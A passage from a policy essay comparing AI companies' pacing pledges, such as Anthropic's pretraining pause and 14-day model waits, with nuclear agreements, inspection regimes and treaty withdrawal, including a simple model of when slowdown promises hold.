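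The estimate covers only the pretraining delay, and moving 100 staff may have a larger effect. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point about what Anthropic stands to lose, but a delay can erase a good part of one company's lead and still barely change when somebody reaches a dangerous capability.

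Anthropic's second promise, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The rule is an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
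| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland. The two sets are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that waiting has a limited effect because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates for waiting also assume that the rule lasts throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only to try it.

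In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's promise of 14-day waits is far too small, and compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If the most dangerous capabilities are six model generations away, as Häggström assumes, the waits would delay them by 84 days in total, and only if Anthropic stopped all its research during each wait.

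Lifland is more favourable and thinks even a short wait is useful practice, but he disagrees with Amodei about what should follow. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research early, show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

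A report summarised by Fudan University concludes that a pause by one laboratory alone would accomplish much less than a joint one. It proposes that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop together, under the same conditions and with effective verification, but nobody has yet agreed to this.

### Why some promises held longer

The promises differ most in what a party gains by keeping them and in how quickly others would notice a breach.

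| Commitment | Precision | Inspection | Reward | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal | Numbers for machines, enrichment and stockpile | IAEA, with a deadline for undeclared sites | Sanctions relief | Parties could stop performing; UN sanctions could return |
| Agreed Framework | Named facilities; vague on enrichment | IAEA at Yongbyon | Fuel oil and two reactors | No set procedure |
| Hague Code | No numbers | Voluntary visits | None | Free |
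| White House accord | Controls and audits, but no speed limit | Independent audits | Government goodwill | Free |
| US–China dialogue | No limits | None | Warnings about incidents | Free |
| Anthropic's pledges | Six weeks, and 14 days per model | Embedded evaluators | Reputation and recruitment | Anthropic decides |

Exact numbers alone do little to make a limit hold. Anthropic's pledges contain them, as the Iran deal did, but Anthropic chose its own numbers and can change them at any time. Amodei believes good practices spread because they attract staff, which pushes competitors to copy them. That may work for practices that barely slow a company down, but fewer competitors would probably copy a company that gave up months of progress.

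Inspection matters because it can shorten the time that cheating goes unnoticed. Suppose that two developers each gain 3 a month if both slow down and 2 if both race, and that a developer that races while the other slows gains 4. Cheating goes unnoticed for k months, and both developers race from then on. If each developer values next month's gain at a fraction δ of this month's, keeping the promise to slow down is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and cheating is worth [4(1 − δ^k) + 2δ^k]/(1 − δ). The promise is worth keeping if δ^k is at least one-half.

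The agreement can survive even if cheating goes unnoticed for 13 months when δ is 0.95, but for only about three months when δ is 0.8. The payoffs are invented, but the calculation suggests that a fast AI race needs faster inspection than a slow nuclear programme did. A developer that expects a few months' lead to be decisive cares little about what happens afterwards, so its δ is low. Inspectors who take a year to find a hidden cluster would then be too slow to sustain the agreement.

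The condition omits both legal form and a risk that proved decisive for Iran, that the other side might withdraw for reasons unrelated to cheating. Iran could have passed every inspection for 15 years and still lost its reward after one American election. South Korea's missile guidelines avoided that problem because successive American presidents supported them.

### Whether a treaty would have changed the outcome

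President Obama's realistic choice was between a political commitment with Iran and no deal, because he could not have won the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, which is 67 votes if every senator is present. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to advance a resolution against the deal, and the other 42 blocked it.

Making the Iran nuclear deal a treaty would probably not have stopped Trump from leaving it. American presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The Senate had approved all three, and no president asked for its consent before leaving. In 2018 Iran challenged the renewed sanctions at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship with the United States. When the court ordered the United States to ease some of the sanctions, Washington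 announced that it was ending the treaty.

Most treaties require notice of withdrawal, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months. But Washington took about that long to restore all its sanctions on Iran, so a similar notice period would have made little practical difference there. North Korea gave almost no notice when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. It had announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended it a day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained.

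A treaty might still have helped indirectly. Foreign banks and manufacturers might have trusted a treaty more. Iran would then have received more of what it had been promised, and American companies would have had more to lose from withdrawal. During talks on reviving the deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and American officials answered that they could not legally give one. A treaty approved by a large majority of senators would at least have shown that both Democrats and Republicans supported it.

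But that support might itself be what makes treaties last. Governments can usually ratify only agreements with broad support at home, so comparing treaties with political commitments partly means comparing popular agreements with unpopular ones. Nearly all the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have stayed in it, but they have more reasons to stay than Trump had to stay in the Iran deal.

For frontier AI, a domestic law may be a better first step than a treaty. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs and deployments. Congress could pass it by ordinary legislation. Companies following legal limits would have a much better defence against an antitrust suit than companies that had agreed on limits privately. A future president acting alone could not lawfully cancel the law,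 though a hostile administration could enforce it weakly. The law would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them.
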